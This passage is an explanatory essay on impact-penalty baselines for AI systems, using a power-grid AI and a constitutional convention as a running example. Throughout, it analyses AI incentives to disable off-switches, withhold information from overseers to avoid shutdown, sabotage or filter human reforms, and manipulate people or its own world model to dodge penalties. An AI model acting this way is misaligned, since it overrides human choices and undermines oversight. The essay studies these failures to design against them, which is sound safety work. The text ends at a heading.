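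The AI blocks the meal because x₀ keeps both tasks available with one step's delay. By the same reasoning, an AI that values open options would want the constitutional convention to delay its vote indefinitely, because until the vote it can still reach both the old constitution and the new one. Krakovna added to the transcript of the AXRP interview that an AI with this incentive might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

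### How a baseline policy removes the incentive

The remedy in the 2020 paper is an imaginary reference agent. While the real AI works on its current task, the reference agent follows the baseline policy from the same starting state for the same number of steps. Both then attempt the same future task, and the real AI gets the reward only once both have reached the goal. If it arrives first, it has to wait. In the formula, the expected value for task i becomes

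$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, m_i)}\big]$$

where m_i is the number of steps the reference agent needs.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the interference incentive in any deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome. The larger of the two step counts can't be smaller than the reference agent's own, so no policy can earn more on any future task than the reference agent's position allows. An AI that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns exactly that maximum.

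In the two-state example, the reference agent ends up in x₁ and can never do the task that needs x₀, so that task is now worth nothing to the real AI. Letting the person eat still earns 0.495β, while blocking the meal earns only about 0.490β because the AI is then a step away from x₁.

The gap between those figures is only 0.005β. The theorem guarantees that the auxiliary reward gives the AI no reason to interfere, but the AI will still block the change if doing so raises its task reward by slightly more than that gap. A grid AI that gets more reward when demand is smooth could easily be in this position. In a deterministic world, the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a decrease-only penalty, which ignores the AI's continued ability to reach x₀. An absolute penalty also counts that ability as a deviation. In this example, the AI's penalty for blocking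 the meal would be about 0.5β, a hundred times as much.

### When chance decides what people do

Elections aren't deterministic, and the theorem doesn't extend to chance events. The 2020 paper describes a room where there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The AI should not interfere if that happens, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases.

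Averaging over the cases where the person does and does not break the vase gives a poor baseline. Suppose the AI's ability to use the vase is worth 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken, and the person has a 10% chance of breaking it if the AI does nothing. The average under inaction is then 0.9. If the AI does nothing and the person breaks the vase, a decrease-only penalty is 0.9, so doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.09. Keeping the person out of the room has no penalty. This baseline also penalizes surprising reforms most. If the new constitution had only a 10% chance of passing, the AI's penalty for its adoption would be nearly as large as under the starting-state baseline.

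Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the AI's effects with what would have happened in the particular case, where the person either comes in or doesn't. In a simulation they can do this by fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines every chance event in the run. The real world has no such seed, and Krakovna told AXRP that the solution was "not very satisfying". *Counterfactual harm* (2022) similarly defines harm relative to a default action. It uses a structural causal model, which represents chance by background variables that stay the same when one asks what a different action would have done. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also subtracts a weighted harm rate, relative to a reference action, from the outcome an AI is trying to improve. Applying either method to a constitutional convention would require a model of what the delegates would have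 decided without the AI.

AUP's own formula avoids the problem in the vase example because it compares the expected value of acting with the expected value of doing nothing, before anyone knows whether the person will come in. Doing nothing therefore gets a penalty of zero whether or not the person comes in, and keeping the person out gets a penalty of 0.1 because it raises the AI's expected ability from 0.9 to 1.

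Lindner and colleagues recommend going further by comparing the *probabilities* of outcomes with and without the AI's actions, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, so that disturbances from other sources average out. In a chaotic world, a small action can eventually change a great deal, including the weather. If the grid AI restores power to one street a minute earlier, polling day may differ in thousands of ways from polling day in the particular world where it did nothing. A penalty on all those differences would discourage every action, and if a designer lowered the penalty's weight to compensate, it might no longer deter real damage. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method for comparing probabilities in this way.

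But comparing probabilities can miss a change in who made the decision. Suppose the new constitution has a 50% chance of passing a public vote. The grid AI tosses a coin and cuts power to the polling stations of whichever side loses the toss. The chance of passing is still 50%, so a measure based only on the probability of each result would detect no change. Comparing the result with what would have happened in that particular vote would detect a change about half the time, when the country ended up with a different constitution from the one its voters would have chosen. Designers seem to need the particular case to protect voters' decisions and the probabilities to cope with chaos, and none of these proposals provides both.

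### Who took the dish

Three studies tested the baselines in gridworlds, simulated worlds made up of a few squares. In the 2019 version of the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, the measure behind AUP. They also varied the discounting and compared decrease-only with absolute penalties. The AI learned by tabular *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the AI behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it did what the test was meant to catch.

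In the sushi world, reaching the goal earned a reward of 50. An AI with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either of two equally long routes and occasionally took the one through the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. With either inaction baseline, both came close to 1. The choice between decrease-only and absolute penalties made little difference. For every combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best-performing one, so the starting-state penalties failed even at their best weight. Because the routes were equally long, even a small penalty for letting the person eat could decide which one the AI took.

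Turner and colleagues got the same pattern in a different world, where a pallet moves toward a person and the AI can block it while heading for its own goal. They compared AUP with *ablated* versions, each with one design choice changed. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and causing the side effect being tested took 2 points off a hidden score. The other four worlds tested whether the agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch, or rescue a vase and then put it back in danger.

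| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP (stepwise, absolute) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decrease-only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a world model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
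| Relative reachability (inaction, decrease-only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Only the agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. The agent with no penalty let it through, so adding the penalty with that baseline caused the blocking.

In the 2020 study, Krakovna and colleagues counted how often an AI interfered with the sushi per episode, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes of training and 10 random seeds. This time the interfering route was longer, so the AI had to go out of its way to take the dish. When the future-task reward was calculated exactly, the AI interfered once per episode without a baseline policy and never with one.

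The researchers also tested a version that could scale to larger worlds, in which a small neural network estimated how well the AI could reach each goal. Over 50 seeds, this AI interfered 0.64 times per episode (±0.07) without the baseline policy and 0.05 times (±0.01) with it. Adding the baseline policy didn't make the AI more careless in the other worlds, where it broke 0.12 vases and trapped 0.22 boxes per episode in both versions.

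The choice of baseline accounted for the difference in all three studies, which used three related measures. But the remaining rate of 0.05 is one spoiled meal in twenty episodes, and it comes from the version that would be needed in a larger world.

### Why plain unreachability doesn't count as a success

One measure, unreachability, passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, meaning that it did not make the AI take the dish. Unreachability measures only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But in that world the AI can't restore the starting state. Even if it saves the sushi, it can't put the dish back at the start of the belt while standing where it began. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 1 whether or not the AI interferes. A DeepMind summary of the first two studies, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, says that the measure avoids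 interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

In the Sokoban-style box puzzle, the AI can reach its goal by pushing the box into the corner or by taking a slightly longer route and pushing it to the side. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because both moves make it impossible to restore the starting position. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

Krakovna calls the sushi result an artifact of the gridworld, but something similar would happen in a country. People age, and nobody can return the country exactly to how it was a year ago. Under this measure and baseline, the grid AI would receive the maximum penalty from the start, so the penalty would give it no further reason to avoid irreversible damage, including damage to the convention.

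### The vase that goes back on the belt

The inaction baseline has a weakness that doesn't show up in the sushi test. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the sushi with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The AI earns 50 for taking it off. The vase would break if the AI did nothing, so an intact vase can count as a deviation for the rest of the episode. An AI using relative reachability with discounting and the inaction baseline scored 0. It took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it would break.

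With the stepwise baseline, the AI did not offset in this way under any measure, because once it had taken the vase off the belt, the vase was off the belt in the baseline too. Under the inaction baseline, it also did not offset when the measure was undiscounted relative reachability with a decrease-only penalty. Taking the vase off is reversible, so it brought no penalty and left the AI nothing to offset. With the absolute version of the penalty, the AI did offset. The starting-state baseline passed the vase test for the same reason it failed the sushi test, since it favors keeping whatever was on the belt at the start.

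Krakovna later blamed the reward in this test, which the AI received only once, for the rescue. If the AI received some reward for every step the vase stayed whole, it would have no reason to break the vase. Because Krakovna had also come to think that an AI should sometimes undo its own effects, the 2020 paper returned to the inaction baseline and relied on the task reward to protect the task's results. Lindner and colleagues object that an AI that keeps receiving reward after it finishes the task has a new reason to avoid being shut down.

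### Which penalties left the off-switch alone

In the off-switch world, the AI can reach its goal only by disabling a switch that would otherwise end the episode. The best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and fails at its task. With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents with absolute versions didn't. Turner and colleagues also found that decrease-only AUP and relative reachability failed, and that only absolute AUP with an inaction or stepwise baseline passed. As with the factory robot that hides from its designers, the decrease-only penalties fail because staying on takes away none of the AI's abilities.

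The size of an absolute penalty can depend heavily on how far ahead the comparison extends. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 250. If the AI can wait one step and still disable the switch, waiting is worth 249, so a comparison one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling it now. Comparing instead with a rollout in which the AI keeps doing nothing and is shut down gives a penalty of about 250. AUP without a world model lacked such rollouts and failed.

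The two studies got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, agents given any penalty with that baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent with starting-state AUP disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. The result for decrease-only penalties also depends on how shutdown works. Krakovna and colleagues report that this result didn't hold in an older test where interruption leaves the AI stuck instead of ending the episode.

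This is a good argument for an absolute penalty if the designer wants people to be able to vote the AI out. But the DeepMind summary warns that such a penalty can hinder desirable change more than a decrease-only penalty would. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five of their tests if it had a stepwise baseline and an absolute penalty. Neither study tried that combination on the off-switch test. If Turner and colleagues are right, AUP did better mainly because of its stepwise baseline and absolute penalty, and less because it measures attainable utility instead of reachability.

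### What a few squares can't show about a country

Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 agents and Turner and colleagues' planning agents had perfect models of what would happen if they did nothing. The 2020 agents estimated this from their own experience of the no-op, which worked about as well in such small worlds. But Naiff and Goel point out that a deployed AI has to calculate the baseline from an imperfect model of the world. If the grid AI wrongly predicts that the convention would fail without it, it is penalized when the convention succeeds, much as it would be under the starting-state baseline. Naiff and Goel also warn that an AI has an incentive to alter its model so that its actions appear low-impact. An AI that wanted to stop the convention could come to believe that the convention would have collapsed anyway, and it would then receive no penalty for blocking it.

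Doing nothing is also harmless in the sushi restaurant, but not on a power grid. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill coffee too, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling it. Similarly, if the grid fails whenever its AI stops working, every polling station loses power in the inaction baseline. A decrease-only penalty would then not discourage the AI from blacking out the polling stations in one district.

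A better default would be some ordinary way of running the grid. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a reference value that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for AIs that can hand decisions to a person. It is the expected performance of an AI that always hands them over. Kosoy's proposal concerns performance, but a designer could adapt it for an impact penalty by comparing the grid under the AI with the grid under human engineers. A blackout in one district would then be a clear difference between the two. The designer would still have to predict what the engineers would have done.

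Krakovna told AXRP that the inaction baseline becomes less relevant the longer an AI acts, because it describes a world in which the AI never acted. Gridworld episodes end quickly, but a grid AI might run for decades. After twenty years, the world without its actions might have different industries, cities and political parties, and perhaps no convention. The stepwise baseline avoids this drift by starting again from the present at every step.

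The person in the sushi restaurant also follows a script, eating the dish if it arrives regardless of what the AI does elsewhere in the room. But a grid AI's outages, prices and published figures can all influence voters before polling day. If voters call a convention because of what they have learned, the inaction baseline still contains the old constitution, so the AI is penalized for their decision.

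## When people change things because of what the AI did

Suppose the grid AI's job is to publish its figures on power cuts, which lead to a new constitution. It publishes them in month 1, people protest in month 2, a convention meets in month 3, and a new constitution takes effect in month 4. The table compares the country with the two inaction baselines, leaving out predictions about later months.

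| Month | Actual country | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | figures public | no figures | no figures |
| 2 | protests | no protests | protests |
| 3 | convention meets | no convention | convention meets |
| 4 | new constitution | old constitution | new constitution |
| 5 | new constitution | old constitution | new constitution |

The country differs from the inaction baseline in every month and will keep differing for as long as the new constitution lasts. It differs from the stepwise baseline only in month 1. Once the figures are out, protests follow even if the AI does nothing in month 2, so the baseline for that month already includes them.

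### A penalty that lasts as long as the reform

With the same numbers as before, a penalty of 0.01 a month and a discount factor of 0.99, the AI's discounted penalties for the new constitution total 1, counted from the month it takes effect. Under the inaction baseline, the AI gains by stopping the convention if it has to give up less than about 1 in task reward to do so. If the convention succeeds anyway, the AI can still gain by reversing the reform, and this incentive doesn't fade, because even ten years later the discounted penalties still to come total 1.

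In *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Turner (2018) calls this kind of problem *clinginess*. A clingy AI tries to stop people from having effects, because its own penalty rises when they do. In an extreme case from the discussion below the post, an AI deflects an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. People go on working, voting and having children, but the baseline contains no human actions. Everything anyone does from then on counts as a deviation, so the AI has an incentive to undo the rescue.

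The inaction baseline can also contain reactions to the AI's *inaction*. Turner noticed that if an AI did nothing, people would quite plausibly decide that the design didn't work and try another one. The grid AI would then compare the country with one where a different AI runs the grid and might have published the figures too.

### Comparing one action at a time

One way to spare people's reactions is to keep them the same in both worlds. Turner writes π_M for the machine's plan and π_H|π_M for what the human does after observing that plan. The AI then pays only for the effects in the first set that are missing from the second:

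$$\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\; \pi_M) \;-\; \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M,\; \varnothing)$$

In the second set, the AI does nothing, but the human behaves as if it had carried out its plan. Citizens who think they have read the figures will call a convention in both worlds, so the AI incurs no penalty for it.

This fails when people couldn't react without what the AI did. In Turner's example, the AI pushes a vase to the left and a human decides to break it, which the human couldn't have done if the vase had stayed where it was. In the comparison world nobody has moved the vase, so it survives, and the AI is penalized for the human's decision. Likewise, if the AI had restored power to the only hall big enough for the convention, the citizens in the comparison world would have nowhere to meet.

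Turner's answer was to compare, for each action in the plan, what happens if the AI stops after that action with what happens if it stops just before. The stepwise baseline is based on the same idea.

With a measure that counts differences in either direction, this baseline even gives a reform some protection. By month 2, the new constitution is the default outcome. If the AI then breaks up the protests and the old constitution survives, that counts as a deviation and the AI is penalized.

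### The first action pays for everything that follows

A stepwise baseline without predictions misses delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the AI did nothing, so the penalty doesn't count the breakage. Inaction rollouts fix this by comparing a forecast made after the action, in which the vase breaks, with a forecast made after a no-op, in which it doesn't.

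But people's reactions are also delayed effects. Only the forecast that starts from the published figures includes the protests, the convention and the new constitution, so the AI is penalized for the entire reform as soon as it publishes.

The next table shows the penalties for three plans as of month 1, counting only the constitution itself. The amounts hold if the rollouts extend far enough ahead and add up the predicted deviations at the same discount factor.

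| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, then leave people alone | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Publish, then break up the protests | 0 | 1.94 |
| Make protest impossible, then publish | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both baselines give publishing the same penalty, because the 1 point of penalty starts three months later and 0.99³ is about 0.97. In the second row, the stepwise baseline discourages the AI from preventing the predicted reform, because it has already penalized the AI for the reform and would add about the same penalty again for preventing it.

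To explain the third row, suppose that before it publishes anything, the AI installs a filter that deletes calls to protest from every website in the country. Nobody is protesting yet, so the filter has nothing to delete, and the constitution is the same in the forecasts with and without it. When the AI then publishes the figures, the filter is already part of the default, so neither forecast includes a convention and the penalty is zero.

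The penalty also depends on how far ahead the rollouts extend. Turner listed the fixed planning period as one of the flaws in the first version of AUP. As the end of the period approaches, the penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact, so the AI might wait until then to act. Constitutional reform can take years, so an AI whose forecasts stop after six months would be penalized for little beyond the protests.

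### Clinginess before and after the act

Krakovna and Turner argued about this case in 2018, in the comments on *Towards a new impact measure*, the post that introduced AUP. Krakovna had listed what each design choice behind AUP and relative reachability seemed to achieve. According to that list, the inaction baseline keeps an AI from interfering with other agents' actions but not with their reactions.

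Turner worried about combining relative reachability with an absolute penalty. When people do something new in response to the AI, some states become easier to reach. An absolute penalty counts that as impact, so the AI would have an incentive to stop anyone from doing anything new. Turner thought this might be the strongest possible incentive for clinginess, and wasn't sure how much a stepwise baseline would reduce it.

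Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline was enough to handle this kind of clinginess, which Krakovna called "ex post". Once the AI has acted, the baseline includes people's reactions, so the AI has no reason to take further steps to counteract them. "Ex ante" clinginess remains, because the rollouts make the AI prefer actions that will lead people to change less. Krakovna thought this was desirable overall, since the same property keeps an AI from avoiding its penalty by working through long chains of small causes or through other people (*scapegoating*).

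Turner agreed that it was a good property for a reasonable person to have. The danger was that the AI would constrain people's reactions in advance as much as it could.

A reply to Turner's earlier post on clinginess had already raised a doubt about this. Putting people in stasis is itself a very large effect, so a penalty for their reactions might only teach the AI to avoid undue influence. That is a reasonable point about stasis, but it doesn't apply to the filter, which leaves people doing what they would have done if the AI had never published. This is exactly the outcome the penalty rewards.

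A reader might not side completely with either Krakovna or Turner, but their disagreement mostly comes down to which actions the AI has available. If it can only choose between ways of publishing the figures, Krakovna's version applies and the AI picks the least disruptive one. If it can also install filters, Turner's fear seems justified. Even the milder version has a drawback for a society that wants to reform itself, since the AI would put the figures in an appendix rather than on the front page.

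Turner's remedy was *intent verification*, which gives the AI an extra penalty of 1.01 for any action that doesn't improve its prospects on its original task compared with doing nothing. The AI can earn at most 1 from the task, so it never takes such an action. The filter doesn't help the AI publish anything, so it would fail the test. But it would pass if the AI were also rewarded for smooth demand and protests made demand fluctuate. Turner also noted that actions must be finely divided for the test to work, because an AI could otherwise hide a forbidden step inside a larger useful one. The formula that Turner and colleagues published in 2019 doesn't include intent verification, so their gridworld results don't show whether it works.

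Under an own-power measure, a decision to switch the AI off affects its penalty more than any other reaction. Suppose each auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the AI stays on and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also the figures show that the AI's scheduling caused the power cuts. If publishing the figures raises the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 45%, each goal's expected value falls from 0.95 to 0.55, and the AI is penalized for that drop.

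Turner saw this as an advantage, because an AI that avoids changing its chance of being shut down will try not to do things people disapprove of. But Turner also expected that if such an AI did cause small, bad impacts, it would do so only when it was practically sure nobody would find out. The AI would therefore have a reason to withhold information that people need when deciding whether to keep it.

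### The open door and the red light

Protecting reactions that are already under way has a drawback. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an AI must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the AI should close the door behind it.

Under the stepwise baseline, the AI has no reason to close the door. The vase breaks in the rollout from the moment the AI opens the door, so the AI is penalized for the vase at that step, whether or not it later closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so letting it break adds no penalty. Suppose the AI gets 1 for reaching the store, and loses 0.3 for the vase and 0.05 for the delay from closing the door. It gets 0.7 in total if it leaves the door open and 0.65 if it closes it. With an absolute penalty, it would get only 0.35 for closing the door, because saving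 the vase also counts as a deviation. Under the inaction baseline, which compares the house with one where the door stayed shut, it gets 0.7 for leaving the door open and 0.95 for closing it.

In the red-light example from *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020), the AI drives a car along a straight road toward a red light with a pedestrian crossing. Once the AI has accelerated, the car keeps moving by default. The AI is penalized for the pedestrian's predicted death when it accelerates, and after that it has no incentive to brake.

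Penalizing the AI at the start has some merit. If its operators switched it off halfway down the road, the car would hit the pedestrian, and Turner wanted AUP to penalize plans that would do damage if someone disabled the AI partway through. But the AI also incurs the penalty when it intends to brake. If the penalty for a death is larger than the reward for arriving, the AI never sets off, and if the penalty is smaller, it sets off and runs the light.

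The grid AI could face a similar choice after an honest mistake. Suppose it discovers, while the convention is meeting, that an error in the published figures makes the power cuts look twice as bad as they were. It ought to publish a correction. Under the stepwise baseline, though, the default is now a convention working from false figures, so the AI gains nothing by correcting them. With an absolute penalty, it is penalized for whatever the correction changes, so the rule that stops it from sabotaging the convention also discourages it from correcting the error.

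Turner's post on clinginess offers a possible solution, which is to penalize the AI only for predicted effects that actually occur under its full plan. Turner argued that an AI that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it hasn't caused a side effect. An AI that closes the door would likewise not be penalized for the vase. But if human reactions counted as effects, the same rule would reward the AI for stopping the convention, because the predicted constitution would never take effect. Turner's rule leaves out what people do, so the AI can avoid a penalty by getting them to cause side effects for it.

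Intent verification makes the door problem worse. Neither closing the door nor braking for a pedestrian helps the AI reach the store, so both would incur the extra penalty of 1.01.

In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post, Turner suggested replacing the no-op with a simpler trained policy that does what should normally happen. Such a policy would brake at red lights, and the real AI would be penalized for failing to brake. For the grid, the policy would presumably correct published errors and leave conventions alone, but someone would have to train it to do both.

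### Why Krakovna and colleagues went back to the inaction baseline

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline in their 2020 paper because of the door example. They reasoned that the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for desirable offsetting as well as undesirable offsetting. The inaction baseline allows both, and they rely on the task reward to discourage the undesirable kind.

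This brings back the problem with human reactions. Take their two-state example again, with x₀ as the old constitution and x₁ as the new one. Let γ be 0.99 and the two future tasks equally likely. This time the AI has just published the figures because its task required it, and the world will move to x₁ unless the AI blocks the reform. The imaginary reference agent has published nothing, so it is still in x₀, one step away from x₁. From then on, the AI's auxiliary reward is

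$$\text{letting it happen: } \gamma\beta \cdot \gamma F(1) \approx 0.490\beta \qquad \text{blocking it: } \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big) \approx 0.985\beta$$

When the change was going to happen anyway, the AI earned slightly more by letting it happen. When people make the same change because of what the AI did, the AI earns about twice as much by blocking it.

This result is compatible with their theorem that following the baseline policy always earns the most auxiliary reward. An AI that stays silent also earns 0.985β. The theorem doesn't cover what the AI should do once it has departed from the baseline policy to do its task.

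Krakovna and colleagues' definition of interference has the same limitation, because it sets the task reward to zero. An AI with no task has no reason to publish the figures, so nobody reacts to them and the test has nothing to detect. Yet they also describe interference informally as deviating from the baseline policy for any purpose other than the current task, which would clearly include blocking the convention. A designer who cares about reactions could run a stricter version of the test that starts just after the AI has published the figures and keeps the original baseline.

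### An AI that would pay to limit its own choices

Stuart Armstrong responded to Krakovna's 2020 post by arguing that the stepwise penalty makes an AI *time-inconsistent*, meaning that its current preferences conflict with the ones it will have later. For example, the AI would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later.

Suppose that in the red-light case, arriving is worth 1, a decrease-only penalty subtracts 0.6 for the pedestrian's death, and braking loses 0.05 through delay. Running the light earns the AI 0.4 and braking earns it 0.35, so it runs the light. Now suppose that before setting off, it can give up 0.1 to install a device that brakes automatically at red lights. Doing nothing after accelerating would then bring the car to a safe stop, so the rollout no longer includes a death. The AI earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.85. It therefore gives up 0.1 in advance to make sure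 it brakes, even though it would not give up 0.05 to brake at the light without the device.

Turner offered a proof in 2018 that AUP is dynamically consistent, at least when the unit for scaling the penalty stays fixed. But Turner's definition only requires the AI to expect that it will later evaluate an action the same way it does now. An AI can satisfy that definition and still buy the device, because the penalty depends on what happens when the AI does nothing, and the device changes that.

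In this case the inconsistency saves a life, but the filter on protest works the same way. The AI sets up the filter beforehand to change what will happen by default, which removes the later penalty. An AI willing to restrict its own future choices to lower its penalty has the same reason to restrict people's choices.

### Repairs through the task reward

Krakovna proposed two changes to make the inaction baseline safer. The first is to keep rewarding the AI for as long as the rescued vase stays off the conveyor belt. If people had asked the AI to draft the constitution, the designer could similarly reward it for every month the constitution stayed in force.

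This works less well for people's reactions. The reward would stop the grid AI from later deleting the figures it was asked to publish, but would not protect the convention, which was never part of the task. To cover the convention, the designer would have to foresee what people might do with the figures and reward the AI for leaving each of those things alone.

The second change is for tasks where the AI is rarely rewarded. Each time it earns a reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state. If the AI earned its reward in month 3, the new baseline would already include the convention and, a month later, the new constitution, so the AI would have no further reason to block either. Krakovna would still add rollouts at each restart so that the AI couldn't escape the penalty for delayed damage, but those rollouts would also count the reactions still to come.

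How well this works depends on how often the AI earns rewards. If the grid AI is rewarded only once a year, it has up to a year to gain from stopping the convention. If it earns a reward for every hour of steady supply, the baseline restarts every hour. This is almost the same as the stepwise baseline, so the AI has little reason to correct its figures.

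## Deciding which human choices the AI must answer for

Each of these baselines compares two courses of events and penalizes the AI for the difference, whether the last step was a physical event, such as a vase falling, or a human choice, such as a country's vote. A designer could instead treat people as agents whose choices are their own, and not penalize the AI for those choices. That requires a rule for telling when a choice is the person's own. Turner tried to supply one in a 2018 post on clinginess, but ran into a trade-off that nobody seems to have fully avoided since.

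### Who started the forest fire

Turner imagines a small forest fire in California and five ways a person could cause it. They could light it themselves or deliberately persuade someone else to light it. They could unintentionally, though perhaps predictably, provoke someone into lighting it. They could set off a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light it. Or they could do something trivial that leads to a fire through the butterfly effect.

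Most people would assign less blame as the list goes on. Turner doubted that this difference holds up if we take it literally, because in every case the fire happens if the person acts and doesn't happen otherwise. We regard some effects as beyond our control largely because we can't foresee them, and an AI with complete knowledge wouldn't have that excuse. But an AI that answers for all five fires has to take precautions against anything anyone might ever do as a result of its actions. Turner proposed modeling people as players in a game who make choices, rather than as objects, which may be useful even if nobody literally escapes determinism.

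The game has one machine and one human, who can stand in for everybody else. If each player moves only once, comparing the machine's move with doing nothing works well. Turner's example is a choice between two buttons, one of which destroys a city for a gain of 0.001, and the comparison detects all the damage, immediate and delayed. Repeated moves are harder. For those, Turner settled on the scheme that compares stopping just after each action with stopping just before it, and counts only effects that also occur under the full plan.

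This scheme probably does count the human's choices, although Turner thought it left them out. Turner clarified that both simulations run on into the future, as rollouts do. When the machine pushes the vase and the human then breaks it, the vase therefore breaks only in the simulation where the machine pushed it, so the machine is penalized for the breakage. Cutting the simulations short would remove that penalty but would also miss delayed damage, so the rule has to track who did what.

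### Why no single share of the blame works

If a designer can keep track of that, they must still decide how much of the penalty for a person's act the AI should bear. If the AI bears all of it, it gains by stopping people from acting, in the extreme case by putting them in stasis. If it bears none, it can avoid the penalty by getting people to take the penalized actions for it. Turner describes a trade-off between the first problem, clinginess, and the second, scapegoating.

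Some made-up numbers show how tight the trade-off can be. An old market hall stands in the way of a new power line. Getting rid of the hall is worth 0.6 to the grid AI's task and carries a penalty of 1, so the AI won't demolish it. It could persuade the town council to demolish it, at a cost of 0.1 in effort. Meanwhile, the AI's published figures on power cuts have led people to call a constitutional convention. The new constitution also carries a penalty of 1, and sabotaging the convention would cost the AI 0.05. If α is the share of the penalty that the AI bears for what people do, then

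$$\text{gain from using the council} = 0.6 - 0.1 - \alpha, \qquad \text{gain from sabotage} = \alpha - 0.05$$

The AI gains from using the council whenever α is below 0.5, and from sabotage whenever α is above 0.05. No single value of α prevents both, and at some values, such as 0.3, the AI does both.

Other numbers could avoid the trade-off, even with a rule this crude. If the figure for sabotage were 0.55, any α between 0.5 and 0.55 would deter the AI from both sabotaging and influencing people. The trade-off arises when people are easy to influence and easy to obstruct, which they probably are for an AI that controls their electricity.

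Turner called the trade-off "potentially fundamental" but didn't claim to have proved it. A proof would need a defined class of penalties, which the post doesn't give. Turner assumes that the machine perfectly predicts other agents and the consequences of its actions, that it can identify every relevant agent, and that it can reason sensibly about what each agent would have done in situations that could never arise. Turner thought identifying every relevant agent would be hard but saw no way to avoid it. The post also assumes that somebody has found a good way to divide the world into objects and measure impact on them, though Turner later drops the part about objects.

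Most of these assumptions make the designer's job easier, so relaxing them is unlikely to remove the trade-off. Getting the list of agents wrong would even add a loophole. If the rule counts other software as agents with choices of their own, the grid AI can write a second program to act for it and avoid the penalty for what that program does.

Turner became more pessimistic about finding a concise rule that avoids difficult value judgments. Such a rule would have to distinguish a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something, after which someone decides to break a vase. Turner suspected that any solution would either limit the information the machine has at each step or work like the Shapley value.

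### Splitting the penalty between the AI and the human

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it. Each party's share is the amount it adds to the result when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Suppose the AI's push alone scuffs the vase, for damage of 0.2. The human can't reach the vase without the push, so the human alone does no damage. Together they destroy it, for damage of 1.

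| Order of joining | AI adds | Human adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then human | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Human, then AI | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The Shapley shares add up to the total damage. Asking how much less damage there would have been without each party can give a different total. Without the AI there would have been no damage, and without the human there would have been 0.8 less, so this test attributes 1.8 in total for damage of 1. It can also attribute too little. In *Causation in the Law*, Antony Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two huntsmen independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment. The victim would still have died if only one had fired, so neither seems responsible under this test. The Shapley value assigns half to each.

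But the rule doesn't help with the gunpoint case. The AI's threat breaks nothing by itself, and the human wouldn't have broken the vase without the threat, so each has a share of 0.5. The split is the same if the AI merely remarks that the vase is ugly and the human then decides to smash it. A designer could raise the AI's share to 1 by treating whatever a person does under threat as something the AI does alone. But the designer would then be deciding beforehand that the choice wasn't the person's own, which the rule was supposed to determine.

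The AI's share of the penalty also depends on how many people are involved. If demolishing the market hall requires the AI's proposal and the signatures of all nine officials, the AI bears a tenth of the penalty. It would bear half if only one official had to sign, so it gains by adding officials who must sign. But if 99 citizens vote on the new constitution, 50 votes are enough, and the reform couldn't happen without the AI's figures, the AI bears half the penalty and each citizen about 0.005. The AI would still have a strong incentive to stop a reform that the voters chose.

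### Free, deliberate and informed

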